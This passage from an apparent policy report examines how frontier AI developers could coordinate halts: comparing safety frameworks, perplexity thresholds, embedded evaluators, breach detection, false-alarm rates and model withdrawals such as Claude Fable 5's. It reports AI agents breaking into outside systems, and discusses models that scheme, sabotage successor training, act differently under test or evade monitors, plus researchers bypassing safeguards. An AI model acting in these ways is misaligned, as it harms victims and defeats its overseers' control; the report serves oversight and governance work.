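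| xAI | Numerical benchmarks for malicious use and loss of control | Conditions for halting deployment, but none for halting development | Unclear |

The word "critical" means different things in these policies. Meta must abandon or change a critical model if it cannot mitigate the model's risks. OpenAI uses Critical to mean a meaningful risk of a qualitatively new kind of severe harm. This classification does not prohibit release, but it requires safeguards even if the company never plans to release the model.

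OpenAI used that freedom in September 2026. On September 1 it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, and two days later it began the rollout. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI said it would limit the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. If these safeguards reduce the risk enough, the release complied with the framework as METR describes it, but OpenAI itself made that judgement. A partner that treated the highest level as a reason to stop would have considered the release a breach.

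Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, also allows the company to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions are sensible, but one developer's weaker safeguards can still lead OpenAI to weaken its own.

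### How Anthropic's pledge became conditional

According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had earlier committed to pause development and deployment if it could not implement adequate safeguards before its models reached the next danger level. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped this commitment. The new version separates what Anthropic expects to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and adds commitments that apply when Anthropic can be confident that other relevant developers are following the same recommendations.

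Anthropic justified the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that if careful developers paused while others did not, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research at the frontier. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments did not seem to make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. According to the Indian Express, the new policy meant that Anthropic would not stop developing a model it classified as dangerous if a competitor had already released one as good or better.

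In April Anthropic added a sentence clarifying that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, and later in the year it paused some training and delayed other training. But a rival cannot rely on Anthropic to pause, because the decision is left to Anthropic's discretion.

Critics and defenders of the revision disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post whose author takes significant responsibility for the change, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy. Earlier versions had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The post accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression of a firmer promise. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had relied on the promises, and that breaking them had made it harder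 for companies to coordinate with each other and with governments in future.

The defenders are right that the old pledge was weaker than it looked, since the company that made it could rewrite it. But Mowshowitz's point matters more for a joint halt, in which each company gives up something valuable because it expects the others to keep their word. A conditional pledge could in principle be a better basis for a joint halt, because rivals would know what Anthropic wants in return. However, there is no published test for "confident". Two developers with such pledges could each wait indefinitely for the other to go first, and neither would be in breach.

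### One test result, two verdicts

Suppose an evaluator asks people with basic scientific training to complete a planning exercise that stands in for work on a known biological weapon. Suppose also that 10 per cent succeed with the tools available in 2021, 38 per cent with the best AI model already on the market, and 40 per cent with a developer's new model.

OpenAI's High level for biology applies when a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021. The new model raises novices' success rate by 30 percentage points over those tools. It would very likely count as High, so OpenAI would need sufficient safeguards before deploying it.

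Under Meta's framework, as quoted by METR, the test is how far a model would "uniquely" enable a threat scenario. On a natural reading, this means comparing the model with what people can already do, including with other companies' models. The new model adds only two points to that, so Meta could judge it below the threshold and release it without extra safeguards. Meta would then be compliant by its own standard and in breach by OpenAI's, although both companies accepted every test result. Meta might also decide differently, since its framework covers whole threat scenarios and one exercise would not settle the matter.

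The choice of baseline matters more as models improve. If five models in a row each add six points, success rises from 10 to 40 per cent without any single release adding much. Measuring against a fixed baseline shows the full rise, which a moving baseline can hide entirely. A moving baseline still has some justification, because holding back a model achieves little if people can get the same help elsewhere. But every developer can make that argument by pointing to the others' models, which leaves no one responsible for the total increase.

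Companies' limits can fail to match even when nobody disputes a test result, because their frameworks cover different risks. OpenAI's framework covers AI self-improvement, but Meta's, in METR's comparison, covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. If a Meta model became able to automate AI research, a partner could not accuse Meta of breaking its own limit, because Meta had not set one for that ability.

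Partners could avoid much of this by naming the baseline, the list of risks and the governing framework in their agreement. A cloud platform that hosts several developers' models could require the same terms from each. Rivals would find agreeing on terms harder because each would first have to accept somebody else's standard.

### A shared measure of capability

On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed a common industry standard. OpenAI set out two principles. The first would limit how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and this limit could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved. The second would let developers pass each capability threshold only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. At the first threshold, they would mainly have to show that people could still monitor what the model was doing.

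The proposed measure is perplexity, used alongside other evaluations. A language model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To calculate log-perplexity, the developer looks up the probability *p* that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and averages the negative logarithms over a text of *N* tokens that the model has not seen:

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × the sum of log *p* over all *N* tokens

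A lower score means better predictions. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.99 means the model was about as uncertain as someone choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens. Pachocki says OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics at 0.76, which corresponds to about 2.1 tokens.

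Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68, though he does not know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before going past it. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of reading the reasoning a model writes as it works. He has not proposed a number for the limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

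The main advantage of perplexity is that it can show a model is more capable before anyone has thought of a test for its new abilities. Microsoft quickly showed that two companies could compare scores, reporting 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to the score for the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). But Microsoft had OpenAI's permission to use its test data, and its model divides text into tokens in the same way as OpenAI's. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI work, called that access a special case and suggested that developers might need a different unit, bits per byte, and new shared test data. OpenAI's published scores also come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot reproduce them.

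A more serious weakness is that perplexity misses improvements made after pretraining. Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4 in 2023 could therefore have let through most of the progress of those years. Perplexity might work as an early warning, but a halt that depended on perplexity alone would encourage developers to seek improvements it does not measure.

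The proposal offers a quantity and part of a test, but no margin and no consequence for breaking the limit. Diario TI relays The Next Web's criticism that OpenAI has not said where the first limit would be, who would check that companies respected it or what would happen if one did not. OpenAI accepts that interpreting the standards will require some judgement, which makes its failure to say who would check compliance a bigger problem.

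### Would a common minimum be too weak?

A voluntary standard needs the consent of everyone it covers, so the least willing company can decide how strict it is. Of the five frameworks above, four had conditions for halting development at the time of METR's comparison, but xAI's had none. A standard containing only what all five already promised would therefore have no such conditions.

A low minimum could pull stricter companies down towards it, even though it does not stop anyone from doing more, because some companies tie their standards to those of their rivals. Anthropic has made its most ambitious commitments depend on what rivals do, and OpenAI may relax its safeguards when a rival has weaker ones.

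Existing rules mostly let companies choose where to set their limits. California's SB 53, as quoted by METR, requires large developers to publish a framework, comply with it and explain the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risk. The EU's Code of Practice goes further by asking signatories to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. These rules make it easier to catch a company that breaks its own limit, but two companies' limits can still differ.

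Amodei wants legislation to play a larger role in setting and enforcing limits. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that government agencies or licensed outsiders would carry out mandatory tests. Under the proposal, training or deployment could be blocked if a model's capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. Federal law would set the minimum, and states could go further. The least willing company could then no longer veto a limit, although companies could still lobby for a lenient one. Amodei has not yet said what the thresholds should be. Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

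Mowshowitz supports a legal minimum but doubts that paperwork will make a reluctant company comply with it. He writes that he does not know how to specify a risk report that xAI or Meta would find difficult to game, and that Anthropic, OpenAI or Google could game one too. Anthropic already has one framework for complying with SB 53 and another, the Responsible Scaling Policy, that he regards as the real one. His objection applies more to required reports and arguments, where a company can satisfy the wording and ignore the purpose, than to a waiting period or a numerical threshold with a fixed test, which leave less to interpret. A common minimum should therefore probably begin with a few such limits, even if they cover only part of the danger.

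## Detecting a breach

A limit with a fixed test leaves little to interpret, but somebody still has to notice when a participant exceeds it. Evidence can come from the participant's own logs, a cloud platform, outside evaluators, rival developers, victims, employees or journalists. The company under suspicion usually has the best evidence.

### How long breaches stayed hidden in 2026

Several developers learned only months later that their models had broken into outside systems. The table gives the dates of the main cases, mostly from the companies' own reports. For some events, only the month is public.

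| Incident | Breach | Discovery | Disclosure | Breach to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | July 11–13 | Mid-July by Hugging Face, July 20 by OpenAI | July 16 by Hugging Face, July 21 by OpenAI | 10 days until OpenAI's statement |
| Three intrusions by Claude models | From April | About July 23 | July 30 | At least three months for the earliest |
| Intrusion by an early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | September 9 | More than seven months |
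| Gemini breaks into three companies | May | Late July, according to Irregular | September 18 | About four months |
| Australian Medicare | June 18 | Unclear | September 10, to the government | 84 days |

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the admissions following the Hugging Face attack included the hacking of an Australian government website. That breach, which involved the public health insurance scheme Medicare, happened on June 18, and the government heard about it 84 days later. Participants who checked each other weekly would have had twelve chances to catch it in that time.

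Slow discovery and slow disclosure need different remedies. Anthropic took about three months to find its April intrusion but only a week to disclose it, so a reporting deadline would have made little difference. It needed to search its records sooner. A deadline would have helped with Google, which disclosed nothing for at least six weeks after Irregular's warning.

There were probably many more incidents. ITPro reports that in November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI and described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". That number is Bonta's allegation, and it may include events far less serious than those in the table.

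### Logs, incident reports and platform records

A developer's own logs are the only source that can cover training, internal use and public release. They record what a model was asked to do, what it did and often the reasoning it wrote. But they are useful only if somebody searches them well. Anthropic's first search missed one of the four intrusions it now knows about. Agents may also act in places the logs don't cover, which weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring made possible.

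The developer also decides who else learns what the logs contain, unless a rule requires it to report. The EU's Code of Practice has the most detailed reporting rules. According to the Future of Life Institute's late 2025 review of developers' practices, signatories must report a serious incident to the authorities within 2 to 15 days, depending on its severity, then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The report must cover the cause, the harm and the model's part in it. Signatories must also give downstream developers, users and third parties a clear way to report incidents to them.

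These deadlines make it harder for a company to keep quiet about an incident it knows of, but a company that has not looked for incidents has none to report. The reports also go to the authorities, not to the other companies in a deployment, which may be running a model with the same fault.

Companies have an agreement to share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The agreement covers flaws that could compromise safety, unauthorised access to frontier models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, which is close to what a joint halt would need. However, the Future of Life Institute found it unclear how, or how much, members used the agreement, and found no public sign that xAI systematically shared such information with anyone. It also found no published framework for reporting serious incidents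 at any of the five large American developers. Its review predates the incidents of 2026, so practice may have improved.

A cloud platform has records that the developer does not control. It can see which accounts use a model, how heavily and from where, and it may notice a customer working around the safeguards, as Amazon reportedly did with Fable 5. But a platform sees little of what developers do on their own machines, and it may not recognise a breach by someone who appears to have authorised access, as the outsiders who reached Mythos Preview presumably did. A platform may also have a commercial reason to report a competitor or to avoid reporting a good customer.

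### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

Outside testing used to be narrower than embedded evaluation. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes independent tests of early versions of the company's models before deployment, starting with GPT-4. Outside teams used their own methods to test, for example, whether a model could plan laboratory work or deceive its overseers. Because they were testing the model itself, they could miss a breach in how the company trained or used it.

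Anthropic promised embedded evaluators in September 2026 and announced the first team a month later. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators, who should have no equity in the company, would see that information and publish their conclusions about the risks, with evidence.

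CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that Anthropic gave six METR employees hardware, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The METR employees may publish assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic can remove only limited kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of model architecture. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, METR may say publicly what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether it agrees with the removal. Anthropic is also encouraging its staff to talk to the team as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks.

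METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers. Organisations in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without permission. Anthropic is also working with the consultancy Accenture and has had early discussions with Hugging Face, which was recently a victim itself, about becoming an evaluator.

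The right to publish matters as much as access for detecting a breach. If METR found that Anthropic had used a new model before its 14-day wait ended, METR could apparently make that public, and Anthropic could not suppress the finding just because it was embarrassing.

Some critics doubt that six people are enough. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, expects the team to use most of its capacity keeping up with internal documents while also designing its own tests, which will leave something unreviewed. He suggests adding evaluators as the models become more capable.

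METR's work at OpenAI supports his concern. The Hugging Face investigation involved so much material that the investigators had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details (quoted in Mother Jones, *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026). More access gives evaluators more to read, and they may then depend on the same kind of system they are supposed to assess.

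Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking, where regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. Aditya Sinha objects in The New Indian Express that bank examiners work for the regulator, whereas an AI developer invites its own evaluators and signs their contracts. He also relays David Sacks's complaint that METR shares investors and staff with Anthropic. A rival that had agreed to stop if METR reported a breach would want to know about these ties, and would probably want a say in choosing the evaluator, even though the ties do not prove that METR would hide a breach.

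### OpenAI's four assessors

On September 12 Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also give outside evaluators employee-like access. The company announced agreements with four organisations on November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a narrower task than METR has at Anthropic.

| Assessor | Length | What it may inspect | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Four months, six people | Selected released and unreleased models, training checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring systems | Agreed claims, models and periods only |
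| METR | Unclear | Checkpoints, task records and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | That one run, in the first phase |
| Transluce | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected alignment tests, past transcripts | No publishing about models used only internally |
| Goodfire | Unclear | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

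Apollo Research studies scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists the four questions its team will examine: whether training rewards a model for subverting its developers' control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

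OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo may talk only to employees OpenAI has authorised, though it can suggest others. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a further rule that Apollo cannot publish what it learned in conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

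METR can set its own priorities within the run it is examining, and will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to let METR assess its monitoring systems. But according to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the alignment assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed in October.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* discloses the pilot's terms. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce accepts no payment and will report which requests OpenAI granted or refused. The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the public version may not include results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If Transluce found a danger in an internal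 prototype like the one behind the Hugging Face attack, it could tell the committee but not the other developers.

Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes. Its researchers will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs, and will publish some of what they learn. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. It could well make OpenAI's models safer, but a partner in a joint agreement would learn little from it about whether OpenAI was staying within the agreed limits.

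### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Transluce says its access in its own pilot is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Talking to employees matters because they can point out what an evaluator has overlooked.

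Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack, until OpenAI fired him and two other safety employees. He called Altman's September promise an "awkward overpromise" and said the company was quietly retreating from it. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to talk to employees who are not on the approved list.

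Mowshowitz seems right both to welcome the agreements, because OpenAI made them voluntarily and with credible partners, and to say that they don't meet the September commitment. He also points out that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House Accord, which asks for less, and did not mention Altman's promise.

For a joint halt, the pilots' narrow scope is a more serious problem than missing Slack messages. Apollo could work for four months within its agreed claims, models and periods and find nothing wrong, without learning what OpenAI was doing elsewhere. Another developer could not rely on that result as evidence that OpenAI was complying. The pilots also end, but an agreement to keep a limit lasts as long as the deployment.

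Apollo Research had made a similar point before it signed. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that embedded evaluations may achieve little if the evaluators have too little access or too few resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. Neither company is known to have an agreement that requires it to stop anything when an evaluator reports a breach.

### May an evaluator warn the other participants?

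An evaluator that works inside several developers could be the first to know that one of them had broken a shared limit. METR is already in this position. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, developers gave it access to their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR first wrote each developer a private report. Each developer then approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report after that.

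This allows METR to compare rival developers without leaking their secrets. But a developer in breach could refuse to approve the release of the fact the others need to know.

OpenAI's terms for an earlier pilot were stricter still. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to the company between July 21 and August 11. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so, so a rival reading the summary could not have known whether something important was missing.

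The newer agreements let evaluators disclose more. METR can publish its findings about Anthropic without approval, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions about OpenAI. Other developers can read the published reports, but these may arrive months after a breach. As far as the public terms show, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has authorised its evaluators to warn a rival privately.

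Developers want the restrictions because they worry that evaluators could carry proprietary information to competitors, especially when one organisation works inside several developers. A joint agreement could address this by having the evaluator tell the other participants only which company had met which trigger, and when. The evaluator would keep the technical details confidential unless the others needed them to check their own models. Every developer would have to accept these terms in advance, because one that had just broken the agreement would have little reason to consent.

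### Rivals, victims, employees and the press

Rival developers have the skill and the motive to find each other's faults. In early summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own internal tests on each other's public models. In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) used simulated scenarios, with some of the external safeguards switched off, to look for flattery, self-preservation, willingness to support misuse and the ability to undermine oversight.

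Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini comparable to its own models but was concerned about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, according to Mezha's *OpenAI та Anthropic провели взаємну оцінку безпеки своїх моделей ШІ*, relaying an Engadget report. OpenAI's tests of Claude included its resistance to jailbreaks and its tendency to make things up. Anthropic did not test GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model.

The tests were useful, but each company saw only what the other had already released and agreed to let it examine. Earlier in the month the companies published their results, Anthropic had blocked OpenAI's access to its tools over a possible breach of its terms of use. Cross-testing therefore depends on access that a developer can withdraw during a dispute, just when the other participants would need it. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reports that the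 companies later came close to a further agreement.

Victims can look for a breach without the developer's permission, and Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. But a victim sees only the breaches that affect it, often cannot tell who is responsible, and may notice nothing, as happened at two of the organisations that Claude broke into. Victims would not help detect a secret training run or a skipped waiting period, since these may not affect anyone outside the company.

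Employees can see this kind of breach because they know which runs are under way and may hear that a manager has overruled a safety team. Yet each sees only part of the company, and the employer controls their jobs and much of what they may disclose. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) argues that OpenAI's dismissal of its safety staff exposed the danger of self-regulation. Koch works for a group that supports AI whistleblowers, so he has a stake in the argument. Even if OpenAI had other reasons for the dismissals, employees who doubt those reasons may be slower to speak up.

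Journalists mostly depend on the other sources, but they can force a company to confirm what it already knows, as happened with Google's May incident. A press report can also reach all the participants at once, unlike an evaluator's private report. But a press report is a poor trigger for a halt, because the reporter may have to protect the source, and the participants then cannot check the evidence.

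### Why training and internal use are harder to verify

Rivals can run the same test on a released model and compare results. During training and internal use, only the company has the model, and the breach may concern what the company did with the model rather than what the model can do.

Sinha points out that a data centre training a successor model looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. He compares this with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where other countries could not detect them from a distance. A joint agreement that likewise restricted only what others could detect would cover releases but not training, although much of the danger may arise in training.

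Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing the finished model is not enough. First, a misaligned model could do serious harm inside the company long before release, for example by sabotaging the training of its successor. Second, many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place it runs the model. Third, models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo argues that testing the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face attack because it arose much earlier in development.

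Confirming compliance is also harder than proving a breach. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) includes, among the claims a developer must be able to make, that its model never attempted subversion during internal use. A single transcript could disprove this claim, but supporting it would take nearly complete records, and an evaluator would also need to know that they were complete. Similarly, one log entry could show that a company broke a promise not to use a new model for research during a waiting period, but the absence of such an entry proves little if the company keeps the log.

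### False alarms and automatic halts

An agreement could make the deployment halt automatically when an alarm goes off. This would be fast, and no participant could stall by debating the alarm. But if breaches are rare, most alarms can be false even when the check is accurate.

As an invented example, suppose six participants each undergo one check a week. At each check, the participant has a 1 per cent chance of being in breach. The check catches 90 per cent of breaches and raises a false alarm in 2 per cent of cases without a breach.

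Of the 312 checks a year, about 3.1 would coincide with a breach, and the check would catch 2.8 of these. The other 309 would produce about 6.2 false alarms. The participants would therefore have about nine alarms a year, and about two in three would be false, even though the check is right 98 per cent of the time.

If every alarm led to a collective halt, each company would stop about nine times a year, usually because of a false alarm. With targeted suspensions, each would stop about once or twice a year. As breaches become rarer, a larger share of alarms are false. If the chance of a breach fell to 0.1 per cent per check, about 96 per cent of alarms would be false. Companies that repeatedly stopped for false alarms would probably start ignoring them or leave the agreement.

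A second check would help a great deal. Suppose it is as accurate as the first, makes its mistakes independently, and runs only after an alarm. The halt then begins only if both checks find a breach.

| In a year | One check | Two checks that agree |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches caught, out of 3.1 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| False alarms | 6.2 | 0.12 |
| Share of alarms that are false | 69% | 5% |

A false halt would then occur about once in eight years, but the participants would miss 19 per cent of breaches at the first check instead of 10 per cent. If a breach continued, the next week's check might detect it.

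The improvement depends on the second check being independent. If it repeated half of the first check's false alarms, more than half of the confirmed alarms would still be false. Two evaluators who read the same logs with the same AI tools could easily repeat each other's mistakes. A victim's network records and the developer's logs would make a better pair, because an error in one is less likely to appear in the other. A check that does not cover a particular system will also miss any breach there, however often it runs, and will not deter anyone who knows about the gap.

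An automatic halt could therefore work in two stages. A single alarm would briefly restrict only the participant concerned, in a way that is easy to reverse, while someone else checked different evidence. If that evidence confirmed the alarm, a wider halt could follow. The participants might still choose to stop after a single alarm for a few kinds of breach, such as agents spreading through outside systems, where waiting for confirmation could do more harm than six false alarms a year.

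## Stopping or rolling back a model that many parties run

Responses to an alarm range from briefly restricting one participant to withdrawing the model from everyone. A developer has several options in between, but only where it still controls access to the model and its contracts let it act.

### From a warning to a shutdown

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes five kinds of measure a developer can take after finding that a released model is dangerous. The measures are meant for models that people use through an interface the developer controls. The table gives some of the paper's examples, with the main weakness of each measure.

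| Measure | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Block named users, or admit only approved ones | A blocked user may return under another name |
| Restrict rates | Cap prompts per hour, end users or applications | One dangerous answer can still get through |
| Restrict features | Filter outputs, shorten the text a model can process at once, stop customers customising it, limit its autonomy | Users may find a way round |
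| Restrict uses | Ban high-stakes applications, cut off web browsing and other tools | The developer has to know what customers are doing |
| Shut down | Withdraw the model, power off its computers, destroy it | Services that depend on the model fail too |

A developer can combine these measures. For instance, it might let outside auditors customise a model while withdrawing that option from everyone else. It can also start with a warning and a deadline for fixing the problem, which is reasonable if a customer has filed a report late but reckless if the customer's agents are attacking someone.

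A rollback can apply to just one request. When a safety classifier blocks a request to Claude Fable 5, the user gets a notice and the older Claude Opus 4.8 handles the request instead, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Customers can withdraw a model from their own staff as well. On March 3, 2026, some users of GitHub Copilot reported that one version of Claude had disappeared from their menus. According to GitHub's *Claude Opus 4.6 Fast not appearing for some Copilot users* (2026), administrators at the users' own organisations had removed it. The users had mistaken a deliberate decision for a fault, and users will probably make the same mistake in any halt that nobody explains to them.

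To choose between these measures, a company needs to know roughly how serious the problem is. The industry has no agreed scale for rating jailbreaks, so Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score how much more a jailbreak lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attack requires and how easily other people could find the technique. For the most severe class, Anthropic promises to start preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity.

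With a common scale, a developer and the platforms hosting its model would be more likely to respond to the same fault in the same way. But this scale covers only jailbreaks, so it would not help them decide what to do about agents that escape from a test.

### Four stages of a response

O'Brien and colleagues divide the response into four stages, which they adapt from cybersecurity.

1. In preparation, the developer works out what could go wrong, sets triggers, writes a plan and decides who has the authority to use it. It also arranges fallbacks for customers and gets partners, such as cloud companies, to adopt the same procedures.
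2. During monitoring, staff watch how the model behaves and how people use it. They also follow outside sources, including the press, and pass serious cases to the people who can act.
3. In execution, the developer applies the restriction, informs the authorities and customers, and moves dependent services to their fallbacks.
4. Recovery covers repairing the model, testing the repair, restoring service and finding the cause. What the developer learns goes back into its preparation.

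One of the paper's hypothetical cases shows why the first stage matters. A company raises its hourly cap on user prompts, and startups respond by building popular autonomous agents that the old cap would have stalled. Journalists then discover that people are using such agents to destabilise a small country. The company restores the old cap for everyone except approved customers in fields such as energy and the emergency services. It lifts the cap months later, after identifying the culprits.

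The cap is crude because it slows innocent users too, but the company can impose it before knowing who is responsible. The company can exempt emergency services immediately only if it already has a list of them.

A coordinated deployment adds the difficulty that plans which are sound individually may not work together. Suppose the developer plans on a cloud platform acting on a phone call, but the platform's procedure requires a written request from a named officer. The model then stays online while the companies look for the officer.

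### How Claude Fable 5 went offline

On the night of June 11, 2026, Amazon gave administration officials its report on how its researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly raised the matter himself, and officials were also worried about unauthorised Chinese access, according to Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026).

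Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that at 1 pm the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw it. Anthropic kept the model online, and the letter imposing export controls arrived that afternoon. Axios reports that the White House sent the letter. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, the Commerce Department imposed the controls and later lifted them.

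AWS announced at 9:26 pm Eastern time, about four hours after the letter reached Anthropic, that it was revoking access, according to the copy of its notice in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). Meanwhile, the programmer Willison (2026) was sending Fable 5 a one-word greeting about once a minute. He got his last answer at 9:57 pm, half an hour after AWS's announcement, and an error message at 9:59 pm, a little over four and a half hours after the letter arrived.

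Anthropic told developers that new sessions would start on the user's default model or on Opus 4.8, according to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida*. It therefore had a fallback ready, but it later confirmed that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

Customers had almost no notice. By contrast, GitHub (2026) gave a month's notice before it retired six models from Copilot on September 1, and it named a replacement for each.

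But Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few services can have come to depend on it. O'Brien and colleagues make the same point about two earlier withdrawals, of Microsoft's chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta's science model Galactica after three days. They worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw a model once many other products rely on it. The speed of June's withdrawal is therefore weak evidence of how quickly anyone could remove a model that customers had been using for a year.

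### Was a shutdown the right measure?

Anthropic thought the order was out of proportion. It tested other models and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same software vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had identified in Amazon's report. In one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had seen the report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions ordinary defenders would ask.

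According to a source familiar with its thinking, the government thought Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access when officials first raised it.

The two sides disagreed partly because Anthropic looked at what the jailbreak had unlocked, which seems to have been little, while officials seem to have looked at the model behind the safeguards. A complete failure of Fable 5's safeguards would have given the public something close to Mythos 5. Anthropic's tests cannot rule out a worse jailbreak, and the company accepts that it probably cannot make any model fully resistant. But if the possibility of a worse jailbreak were enough to justify a withdrawal, hardly any powerful model could stay on the market.

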